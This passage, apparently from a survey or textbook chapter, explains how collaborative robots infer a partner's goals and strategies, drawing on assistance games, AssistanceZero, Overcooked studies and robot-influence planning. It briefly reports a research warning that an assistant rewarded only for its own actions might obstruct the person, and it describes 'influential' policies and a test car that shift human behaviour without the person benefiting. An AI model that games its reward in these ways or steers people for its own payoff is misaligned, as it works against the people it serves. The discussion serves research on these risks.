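A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together have the highest expected reward. Designers don't have to add teaching or learning as objectives, because both players get more of the shared reward when the human makes the goal clear and the robot finds it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any such game reduces to a partially observable decision process for a single planner, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal. In an optimal solution, the robot needs to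 remember only its current belief about the goal. The result assumes that the two could agree on their policies before the human learned the goal, which strangers at a block table can't do.

One of their examples shows why acting like an expert can be a bad way to show a robot what one wants. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, and the robot starts out treating every preference as equally likely. An expert working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would infer a nearly even preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose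 0.04 on their own items but gain 3.2 on the robot's, even if the robot assumed that the person was acting like an expert working alone.

People may also convey information by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves a cooking game in which the robot must infer the recipe. In one situation, the person's best move is to wait, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot. Waiting would only waste time if the person were cooking alone.

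### Reading a move as a message

Researchers call a person's choice pedagogic when the person makes it partly to inform, and a robot's reading pragmatic when the robot assumes that the choice was meant to inform. In principle each side could reason about the other without end. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop after four levels:

1. H0 is a human expert who ignores the robot and chooses by softmax.
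2. R1 is a robot that assumes its partner is H0. This is the robot that runs into the ceiling.
3. H2 is a human who predicts how R1 will respond to each move and chooses with that in mind.
4. R3 is a robot that assumes its partner is H2. This is the one that actually runs, and the other three are models inside its software.

With a prior of 0.25 and a blocks-beside move by the person, R1 prefers to put the last block on top, but only slightly. If R1 also chooses by softmax with β = 1, it puts the last block at the side about 40% of the time. H2 takes this into account. Using the game's payoffs, H2 expects the following from each move:

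| Person's move | If the person wants both blocks beside the stack | If the person wants one on top |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The side was a good move for H0 under both goals, but for H2 it is best only under the first goal, and the top is best under the second. R3 can therefore infer from a block at the side that the goal is "both beside", and it puts the last block there too. If H2 reliably takes the better option, R3's belief in the shape the person wants approaches certainty from any prior above zero.

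Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution under two conditions. The best moves for each goal, as H2 sees them, must not overlap with those for any other goal. The signalling move plus the robot's best reply must also earn as much as the team could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call games that meet both conditions action-separable. Their algorithm checks the conditions, reports failure if either does not hold, and takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player. Many tasks will fail the check. The cooking game may be one of them, because a person who waits in order to signal uses up a turn.

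The results come from calculations on the four-block game. Across the range of priors, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling, while R3's passes one-half and approaches one as the assumed person becomes more careful. At a prior of 0.25, if H2 chooses between the values in the table with β = 1, R3's belief after a side move is about 0.40, but it rises to 0.86 if H2 is more careful, with β = 5.

The solution also depends on the imagined R1 making mistakes. If R1 always took the option it rated highest, both of the person's moves would lead to the rival shape, H2 would have no reason to prefer either, and R3 could infer nothing from the choice. H2 prefers one move only because R1 might make a mistake. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as R1 becomes more reliable, so the person has to respond to smaller and smaller differences between the moves. A perfectly rational person could do this,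 but it is hard to believe that people at a table reason about the mistakes of an imaginary robot.

They may not need to, because the resulting convention is simple. A person who wants both blocks beside the stack starts at the side, and a person who wants one on top starts at the top. People might adopt this convention without any of the reasoning behind it. But *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which brought this kind of mutual interpretation into assistance games, warned that the solution may not be unique. With two moves and two readings, either pairing can work equally well if both sides happen to pick the same one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the expert working alone as the common starting point that picks out one pairing. That is a reasonable guess about what people find natural, but they did not test it on people.

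### People who are not sending messages

A robot that assumes its partner means every action as a message will sometimes infer a message the partner didn't intend. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person walk to learn whether it may step on the grass. A person who wanted to show that walking on the grass is allowed would deliberately do so. If the robot expects this and sees the person walk on the pavement, it will conclude that the grass is forbidden, even though the person may just have happened to take the pavement.

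Milli and Dragan proved that one kind of mistake is never worse than the other. Call a person literal if they just do the task and pedagogic if they also try to inform, and name each robot after the person it expects. In any game with a shared payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. Literal robot, pedagogic person
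3. Literal robot, literal person
4. Pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof ranks the four pairings of person and robot in three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best reply to the pedagogic person, so this pairing does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. That second pairing does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot, because the pedagogic person improves on the literal one when the robot is literal. The literal robot is the best reply to the literal person, so this third pairing does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will work with risks less with the literal robot.

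They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colors of tile, each either safe or costly. In half of the experiment, people were asked only to score points. In the other half, they also earned points when a learner who had watched them did well later. The robot had to infer which colors were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. In simulations, that mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. The mix did not explain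 the whole gap, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified ways in which people depart from the model.

Predicting the person's moves more accurately did not fix this. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better, but the robot that used it was no better at inferring the safe colors. They also give a small example in which the model that predicts behavior better is worse at inferring goals. A model can badly underestimate how often people make a move that reveals their goal and still infer the goal correctly when they make it. Inference depends on modeling the ambiguous moves accurately. Choosing a partner model by how well it predicts the next action could therefore favor one that is worse at inferring goals.

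Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that reads moves pragmatically responds more to what the person does, however accurate its model is, and so gives the person more control over the outcome. Their game shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a quarter of people want both blocks beside the stack, the robot knows this, and everyone is literal. The literal robot always ends up with the rival shape, so it satisfies 75% of people. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who wants both blocks beside the stack but misreads the half of the others who happened to start at the side, so it satisfies only 62.5%, as Milli and Dragan would expect. It satisfies more people than the literal robot once more than a third of people choose their moves to inform it, and it satisfies everyone if all of them do.

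With the pragmatic robot, though, everyone has a move that gets them their shape, even if some don't know which one it is, while a quarter of people have no such move with the literal robot. That seems worth a lower success rate at first for someone who works with the same robot every day, since they can learn the convention after a mistake or two. For a one-off encounter with a stranger, the literal reading is safer. The experiment that Milli and Dragan reanalyzed can't settle the matter, because its participants gave demonstrations without seeing how a robot interpreted them, so they had no chance to adjust.

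### AssistanceZero

Another response to the same problem is to use data to model how people behave, then train the robot with that model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero*, using an assistance game set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can also place and break blocks. An action earns one point if it brings the structure closer to the plan and loses one if it takes it further away. The 11 by 10 by 10 grid and ten block types allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty.

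A standard trial-and-error learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), failed at this. Early in training, the assistant mostly guessed wrong and lost points for building, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several adjusted versions built about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

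AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search requires estimates of what each move leads to and how good it is, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. With the same simulated person as PPO, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the person's building actions fell from 200 to 158.

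The choice of simulated person also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that simply maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a mixture that searches for good moves while staying close to the imitation, and it matched people's building speed. One of the poor predictors was a version of the softmax rule, which is a reason to be cautious about that rule.

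They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained the way companies train many language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do. Another had further training to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
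| Also trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers, in varying order and without knowing which helper was which. They rated the helpers' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

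The comparison somewhat favoured AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The study was also small, and 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale. Still, it shows that a robot can keep track of a very large number of possible goals and help people while it is unsure which goal they have. It doesn't show that people and the assistant developed a shared way of signalling. The assistant trained against a fixed model of the person, so it learned the signals already in the recordings, and the model did not learn to teach it. Mistakes were also easy to fix, as in the online game that Liu and colleagues used, since removing a wrong block takes one action.

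### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If the person's goal isn't among the candidates, the robot divides its belief among wrong goals and can become very sure of one of them. Suppose the person at the block table is building a low wall, but the robot considers only the tower and the bridge, at even odds. The person puts a third cube right next to the second. That move has a probability of 0.01 if the goal is the tower and 0.05 if it is the bridge, so the robot's belief in the bridge rises to 0.83. The move is unlikely under either goal, but the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

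The robot can notice this if it keeps the number the rule divides by, which is the overall probability it gave the move. Here that probability was just 0.03, and a run of such low values suggests that something is missing from the list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's analysis excludes moves that are unlikely under every goal, because they reason that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Not acting prevents harm, but the person gets no help.

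*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed goal of an assistance game with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Someone planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" when asked. The agent's reward is the number of current goals it has satisfied. Exact inference over anything a person could say is impossible, so a language model proposes goals from the conversation, compares them in pairs to judge which fits better, and drops the weak ones. Ma and colleagues report that the method did better than systems without explicit goal tracking in grocery shopping, a simulated household and programming, but they don't claim that it is guaranteed to find the right goals. The method suits the person who hasn't yet decided between the tower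 and the bridge, because it doesn't assume that they had a finished goal from the start.

A robot can also infer a person's goal from what they do. Earlier systems for joystick-controlled arms mostly limited goals to places or previously seen behaviors, whereas *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses large pretrained models to propose subtasks such as "open the oven" during the task. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine actions with speech in a cooking task. If a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, a language model lists and scores dishes that fit both. The robot fetches the pasta, which most of those dishes need, and can guess the sauce later.

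When the robot can't tell the remaining dishes apart, it may ask. Ghose and colleagues have it do so when

H > C(t) · log n

H is the entropy of the robot's belief, which measures its uncertainty, and n is the number of plausible goals. C(t) is the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The highest entropy that n goals can have is log n, so H / log n is the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. The robot asks a question when this share exceeds C(t). If the tower has a probability of 0.18 and the bridge 0.82, the share is 67%, so the robot would ask if C(t) were below 0.67. It picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, it would ask "warm or chilled?" to tell oatmeal from a fruit parfait, because "sweet or savory?" would not separate them.

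In simulated cooking and a small real-world trial, Ghose and colleagues report steadier predictions and significantly fewer mistakes than with speech alone, actions alone or Ma and colleagues' method. The probabilities in these systems deserve some caution because they come from a language model's judgment of how well a goal fits, rather than from counts of how often people with that goal act that way. A robot that treats such a score as a measured frequency could ask too rarely or use up the long block too soon.

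The robot can also get past the inference ceiling by asking the person, without reasoning about imagined partners. After the person's side move in the four-block game, the literal robot's belief is split 0.40 to 0.60, which is 97% of the maximum uncertainty. Under the rule of Ghose and colleagues, the robot would ask which shape the person wants at any interruption cost below 0.97, and a one-word answer would be enough for the person to get that shape.

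## Identifying the partner's strategy

After the person at the block table answers "bridge", the robot still doesn't know how they plan to build it. Some people would set both supports and expect the robot to bring the long block. Others would set one cube and wait for the robot to match it, or repeat whatever worked last time. *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) describes a person and a robot making a sandwich. Both understand the goal, but each fetches condiments and expects the other to get the bread, so they end up with twice the condiments and no bread.

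A strategy is a policy that depends on the goal and on what the robot does:

π_z(a | s, g, h)

This is the probability that a partner with strategy z takes action a in state s, given goal g and the robot's behavior so far, h. Two bridge builders may act alike as long as the robot keeps still. When it reaches for the long block, one lets it and the other grabs the block first. The robot can hold a single belief over goals and strategies together:

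P(g, z | moves) ∝ P(g) · P(z | g) · Π π_z(aₜ | sₜ, g, hₜ)

The product runs over the person's moves. Ghose and colleagues average over the strategies for each goal, which is enough to infer the person's goal. A robot that treats the strategies separately can also tell whether to place the second cube or leave it.

### Agents that practiced with copies of themselves

Most experiments on this problem use versions of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a small kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two players put three onions in a pot, let them cook, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. They repeat this as many times as they can, and both earn the same reward for each soup. Its five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the players easily collide,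 in Coordination Ring they have to agree which way round to walk, and in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone.

Programs that play Go and similar games at expert level have learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. This works in competition because a player who prepares for a perfect opponent benefits when the opponent makes a mistake. When the players share a payoff, a mistake by either player lowers it for both. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent picks a branch of a game that is worth 8 if the person also plays perfectly, but gets 1 when the person doesn't. Copies can also settle on private conventions. Agents that trained together on the card game Hanabi used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would not immediately understand.

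Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between two people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one agent, trained either with the human model, by self-play, or with a population of other agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two.

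The self-play agents failed mostly because they had learned only one way to do the job. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring they usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people who didn't until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. It held to the shorter path when it was carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when it was carrying onions.

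It isn't clear how much this agent had learned about people. The human model behaved erratically, so training with it may just have exposed the agent to more kinds of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but didn't rule it out. They suggested that self-play might do better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens at once, and later work took up that suggestion.

### A library of partners

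A single model of human play also misses minority strategies. If most recorded players walk clockwise, an agent trained on the average will be badly prepared for players who don't. In ad hoc teamwork, where an agent cooperates with an unfamiliar partner without prior arrangement, researchers address this by giving the agent a library of partner types. Zhao and colleagues describe an algorithm by Samuel Barrett and co-workers that builds this library from experience with earlier teammates. It either learns models of those teammates' behavior and uses them to plan, or learns a good policy for working with each teammate and picks one for the new partner.

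Suppose the robot's library for the block table contains two strategies, leader and follower, which it initially considers equally likely. After the first support is up, the robot keeps still and the person pauses. If a leader has a 0.2 probability of pausing here and a follower has a 0.8 probability, the robot's belief that the person is a follower rises to 0.80. A second such pause raises it to 0.94, so the robot should place the next cube itself.

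Zhao and colleagues built their library from the games that Carroll's group had recorded. They reduced each game to a sequence of tasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and compressed the sequences with a hidden Markov model, which represents a series of events with a smaller number of unseen stages. They then grouped similar games. Each group stands for a strategy of the whole pair, such as one where the players specialize or one where each does whatever task comes next. They trained an agent to play each strategy.

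With a new partner, the agent tracks how badly each strategy k has predicted the person's moves:

d_k = Σ γ^(age of move) · [highest probability k gave any action − probability k gave the actual one]

Since γ is below 1, old moves count for less. Strategy k has weight (1 − D_k) / (K − 1), where D_k is its share of the total error and K is the number of strategies. The strategies vote on the agent's next action with these weights. The drawback is that no weight can exceed 1/(K − 1). With two strategies, the better one can get all the weight, but with five, the best one can get at most a quarter, and the other four can outvote it however poorly they fit.

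In a test, 125 people each played one-minute rounds in all five kitchens, once with this agent and once with an agent trained on a single averaged human model. With the strategy-matching agent, people served significantly more orders in two kitchens, with no significant difference in the other three, and the partners spent more time working simultaneously in four of the five. But people preferred the strategy-matching agent in only one kitchen, and preferred the averaged agent in another, Coordination Ring. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their strategy-specific agents often ended up acting like the averaged agent. They also found in simulation that pairs following different strategies sometimes did better than matched pairs, so a robot that has correctly identified its partner's strategy still has to work out the best response.

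### Who is doing what

A robot often doesn't need to know what type of person it is working with if it knows which job the person has just taken on. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for inferring this, called Bayesian Delegation. It maintains a probability distribution over allocations, the possible ways of assigning everyone to subtasks. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations, including the two in which both cooks work on the same subtask. The prior favors subtasks that the cooks can finish soon, and the likelihood of a move is calculated with the softmax rule from the move's value for the assigned subtask.

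Suppose a person and a robot have to chop a tomato and some lettuce for a salad. The robot's prior favors splitting the work. A cook assigned to an ingredient steps towards it with probability 0.6, while a cook assigned to the other ingredient does so with probability 0.2. The person steps towards the tomato while the robot stays put. The robot's staying put is equally likely under every allocation.

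| Allocation | Prior | After the person's step | After both move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on tomato, robot on lettuce | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Person on lettuce, robot on tomato | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Both on tomato | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Both on lettuce | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The robot acts on the most probable allocation, so after the first step it heads for the lettuce. In the last column, the person has taken another step towards the tomato, and the robot has taken its first towards the lettuce. The robot also counts its own move as evidence, even though it already knew its own intention. Wang and colleagues designed it this way so that each agent reasons only from what both can see, which helps their beliefs converge without communication.

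If the most probable allocation puts both cooks on the same subtask, the robot plans as though it controlled both of them, then carries out its own part. This lets it discover, for instance, that one cook can pass food over a counter to the other. But the robot can't tell when its own part is done. It should turn to the tomato after passing the lettuce, yet the method treats the robot as still busy with the lettuce until someone has chopped it.

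Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents. One starts with all allocations equally likely, one never revises its prior, one rules out joint work, and a greedy one ignores its partner. The table gives the average number of time steps to finish a recipe, with a limit of 100.

| Agent | Two of the same kind | Paired with the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 48.3 |
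| Equal starting odds | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Never revises | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| No joint work | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 63.4 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from considering joint work and starting with a sensible prior. Revising the belief saved only about two steps when both agents were of the same kind. It helped more when the partner was the greedy agent, with Bayesian Delegation needing 58.9 steps and the agent that never revises needing 63.3. No human played with these agents, but 45 people watched six short scenes and judged what each cook was working on. Their judgments agreed better with Bayesian Delegation than with any of the four alternatives.

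### A partner who models the robot

The person may also be predicting the robot. An interactive partially observable decision process represents this by adding the partner's own model to the hidden state. That model includes the partner's beliefs, which may be about the robot, whose beliefs may be about the partner, and so on. To give the nesting a bottom, the designer starts from an agent at level 0, which treats others as part of the surroundings. An agent at level k then has a belief over S × Mₖ₋₁, where S is the set of physical states and Mₖ₋₁ is the set of possible partners at the level below. With two cubes and the long block still on the table, the levels might look like this:

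- A level-0 person takes the nearest cube without considering the robot.
- A level-1 robot expects this, leaves the cube and gets ready to bring the long block.
- A level-2 person expects the robot to bring the block, and so doesn't touch it.
- A level-3 robot takes the untouched block as an invitation.

A level-1 robot might take the same untouched block as a sign that the person doesn't want a bridge.

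The computation grows quickly with each level of prediction. To predict its partner, the robot has to solve the partner's planning problem, which includes predicting the robot and so solving another planning problem. If each agent considers five possible models of the other at every level, a level-3 robot has 125 problems to solve at the bottom level alone. It also has to update its nested beliefs after every move. Even five models is a simplification, because beliefs are probabilities and can take any value in a continuous range.

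Designers therefore usually stop after a level or two. When two cooks have different subtasks, Wang and colleagues have each cook predict the other with a level-0 model and plan a level-1 response. Stopping early also limits the harm from overestimating the partner. A deeper model helps only if the person reasons that far. A robot that wrongly assumes so will read unintended meaning into ordinary moves, as Milli and Dragan showed for people who weren't trying to teach. Shallow models can also fail. If two agents meet in a narrow gap and each expects the other to stand still, both may step aside in the same direction, and then both step back.

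### Training with varied partners

Recordings of people are expensive, and a library made from them contains only what those people did, so researchers have looked for ways to generate varied partners by computer. In fictitious co-play (2021), an agent trains with many self-play agents and with copies of them saved partway through training, which stand in for less skilled partners. Other methods reward the training partners for differing from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one of these methods, CoMeDi, with people in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi was the only agent in the test that beat the average score of 3.25 for people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045).

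An agent trained with varied partners can still coordinate poorly with new ones if the training partners don't differ enough. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used a task in which four agents start from one cell and must reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and agents trained by self-play settle on one convention. These agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents trained separately by the same method. With fictitious co-play, the score with separately trained agents rose to just 236. Kang and colleagues then penalized the training partners for entering certain states, which forced them to find other ways of finishing the task. An agent trained with these partners scored 957 with separately trained agents.

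Those scores come from programs playing with other programs. Many studies also use learned human models in place of people, which is risky. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such models with recorded human players in three kitchens, measuring the share of onions and deliveries each player handled, and found that the models covered only part of the human range.

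Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six self-play agents across a large number of computer-generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all these versions as partners. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it couldn't do well without anticipating its partner. Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of Carroll's kitchens. It earned a significantly higher average return than each of the others, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other agents came from methods that train separately for each one.

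This gives some support to the idea that variety matters more than human data, since the agent had trained on no human play. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test an agent trained with a human model, so the question isn't settled. They also found that varied kitchens alone were not enough. In a simpler foraging task with new partners and new locations, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts performed about half as well as one that had also trained with varied partners.

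### Partners who switch

A robot that has become very confident about its partner's strategy is slow to adjust when the partner changes it. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on strategies A and B, and each of the person's moves is four times as likely under A as under B. After ten such moves, Bayes' rule puts the odds on A at about a million to one. If the person then switches to B, and each move favors B by the same factor, the robot needs eleven moves before it considers B more likely, and the task may be finished by then.

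*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent called TALENTS that handles this with a method known as fixed share. After each update, the agent takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the K strategies:

new weight = (1 − α) · updated weight + α / K

No strategy's probability can then fall below α/K. In the example with two strategies, α = 0.05 caps the belief in A at about 0.97, and the robot favors B after three moves instead of eleven. The robot is also easier to mislead, because it can mistake a few slips in a row for a change of strategy.

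TALENTS learns partner strategies from games between artificial agents. A neural network compresses the way each agent plays into a few numbers, and the designers group similar results into types. The network also generates partners of each type, and the TALENTS agent practices with them while being told their type. With a new partner, it compares the partner's moves with those predicted for each type. It uses a method called fixed share to keep updating its estimate in case the partner's strategy changes. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through simulated games, a version without fixed share scored lower in the second half.

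In a test with human partners, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents in one of three kitchens. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two rival agents, one of which trained on generated partners without sorting them into types. Only the simulation compared versions of TALENTS with and without fixed share, so the test with people doesn't show how much fixed share contributed. In simulated games in a kitchen that fixes who does what, an agent without strategy inference usually did better than TALENTS. Identifying a strategy is of little use when the layout leaves the partner no choice, and TALENTS had spent part of its training with partners who rarely got anything done.

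The paper also claims that against a partner with a truly new strategy, the agent will do no worse than if it had played the best reply to the closest strategy in its library. This seems too strong, because the guarantee behind fixed share concerns how well the agent predicts its partner's moves, and two strategies with almost the same predicted moves can still require very different replies. People also switch strategies partly in response to the robot. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to keep out of the way of self-play agents that kept to one route.

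### The same moves for different reasons

Several explanations can fit the same behavior, even when the partner never changes. In one of Carroll's kitchens, the person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while another pot still needs an onion. The layout makes the person faster at adding onions and the robot faster at delivering, so the best plan is for the person to fetch the onion, but they seem about to pick up a plate. The reason could be skill, if they haven't noticed the better plan; strategy, if they prefer to deliver every soup they cook; or a different goal, if they care more about getting this soup out now than about the total.

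If the person's moves are equally likely under all three explanations, watching them take ten more plates won't help the robot tell which is right. But the best response depends on the explanation. A beginner may soon discover the better plan, whereas someone with a settled habit will probably keep delivering, so the robot would have to plan around the habit.

The methods in this section separate these explanations only partly. Ghose and colleagues criticize Bayesian Delegation for giving too much weight to steps that many recipes share, which leaves its belief spread over several goals. Zhang and colleagues' agent mostly detects its partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether an artificial partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the agent acted on the difference. In Coordination Ring, it put an onion in the nearest pot when a well-trained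 partner would help fill that pot. With a less trained partner, it finished the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. The classifier's estimates for people loosely matched the experience they reported. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the internal state captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends. The agent's predictions were also more accurate for people who played well, so it may be least reliable with the beginners who need the most help.

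The robot needs a situation where the explanations imply different moves to tell them apart, such as when both pots in the plate example are short of onions and no soup is ready. A person who always delivers might still fetch a plate and wait, while one who had only overlooked the unfilled pot would probably get an onion.

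## Predicting how the robot's actions change what the partner does

A robot's moves affect which situations come up, so it can help bring about one that reveals what its partner is doing instead of waiting for it. Its moves also change how the person acts. If the robot reaches for the long block, a person who was about to take it may draw back. A robot that forecasts the person's next move and plans around the forecast will miss this effect.

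### Two ways to plan

Let a_R be a sequence of actions the robot is considering and R_R the total reward it expects from them. The two kinds of planner solve different problems:

Predict, then plan: a_R* = argmax R_R(s, a_R, â_H)

Predict for each plan: a_R* = argmax R_R(s, a_R, g(s, a_R))

The argmax picks the sequence with the highest reward. The first problem uses â_H, a single forecast of the person's actions based on what has happened so far, while the second uses g, a model that gives a separate forecast for every plan the robot might carry out. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) shows that much of the work on robot influence fits the second form and differs mainly in the choice of g.

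Suppose the robot needs a cube from the far side of the table, and the person seems about to reach across the same space. Getting the cube earns 2 points, bumping arms loses 5, and waiting earns 0.

| Forecast | Chance that the person reaches too | Expected value of reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot's plan | 0.8 | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.6 |
| Assumes the robot visibly starts to reach | 0.1 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 |

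With the first forecast the robot waits, and a car that planned this way might never merge into heavy traffic. With the second it reaches, which breaks even only if the person draws back at least 71% of the time. If the true figure is 50%, reaching loses 1.5 points on average. Errors in g are risky because the robot deliberately puts itself where it needs the person to react as predicted.

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential only if the person acts differently in response to it and it earns the robot more reward than the robot's original policy did. The definition doesn't require the person to benefit.

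### From fixed responses to changing ones

In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied the second form to autonomous cars. As Sagheb and colleagues set out the method, the car's model of the driver is itself an optimization:

g(s, a_R) = argmax R_H(s, a_R, a_H)

The car picks the plan that works out best for the car once the driver responds, and the driver responds with the actions a_H that are best for the driver given that plan. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The method no longer assumes that the driver ignores the car, but it still assumes that the car has an accurate model of what the driver wants, that the driver can anticipate the car's next actions and respond perfectly, and that the same move always gets the same response.

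Sagheb and colleagues tested the last of these assumptions with 45 people online and ten at a steering wheel. Each person met a simulated car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing the person down, while the person scored points for making progress. People learned what the car would do and stopped giving way. The online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers made significantly more progress by the end in all three settings, although they had already practiced to expert level.

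Another weakness of the optimal-response model is that it treats everyone alike. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, instead modeled a person with a short memory who may or may not be willing to adapt. In their task, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The person prefers one direction, but the robot rates the opposite direction as better. If they push against each other with equal force, the table does not move.

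In the model, the person infers a joint plan from the robot's last few moves and switches to it with some probability, called the person's adaptability. The robot can't observe this probability, so it follows its own plan for a while and watches whether the person switches. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) shows the resulting policy as a tree. On one branch the robot concludes that the person won't adapt and moves the table their way, and on two others it concludes that they will and guides them to its own plan.

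Suppose that when the robot pushes for its own plan, half of people switch to it with probability 0.8 at each step and the other half with probability 0.2. The team gains 2 points if the person switches and loses 1 for each step they don't. The first push has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot tries it. If the person doesn't switch, the probability that they are in the more adaptable half falls to 0.2, and the probability that they switch at the next step falls to 0.32. A second push would have an expected value of 0.32 × 2 − 0.68 × 1 = −0.04, so the robot gives way.

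Nikolaidis and colleagues report that in experiments with people, this approach made teams more effective than having only the robot adapt, and that people continued to trust the robot. The comparison favors guidance partly because the designers had decided which direction was better, so a person with a good reason to choose the other direction would count as poorly adapted.

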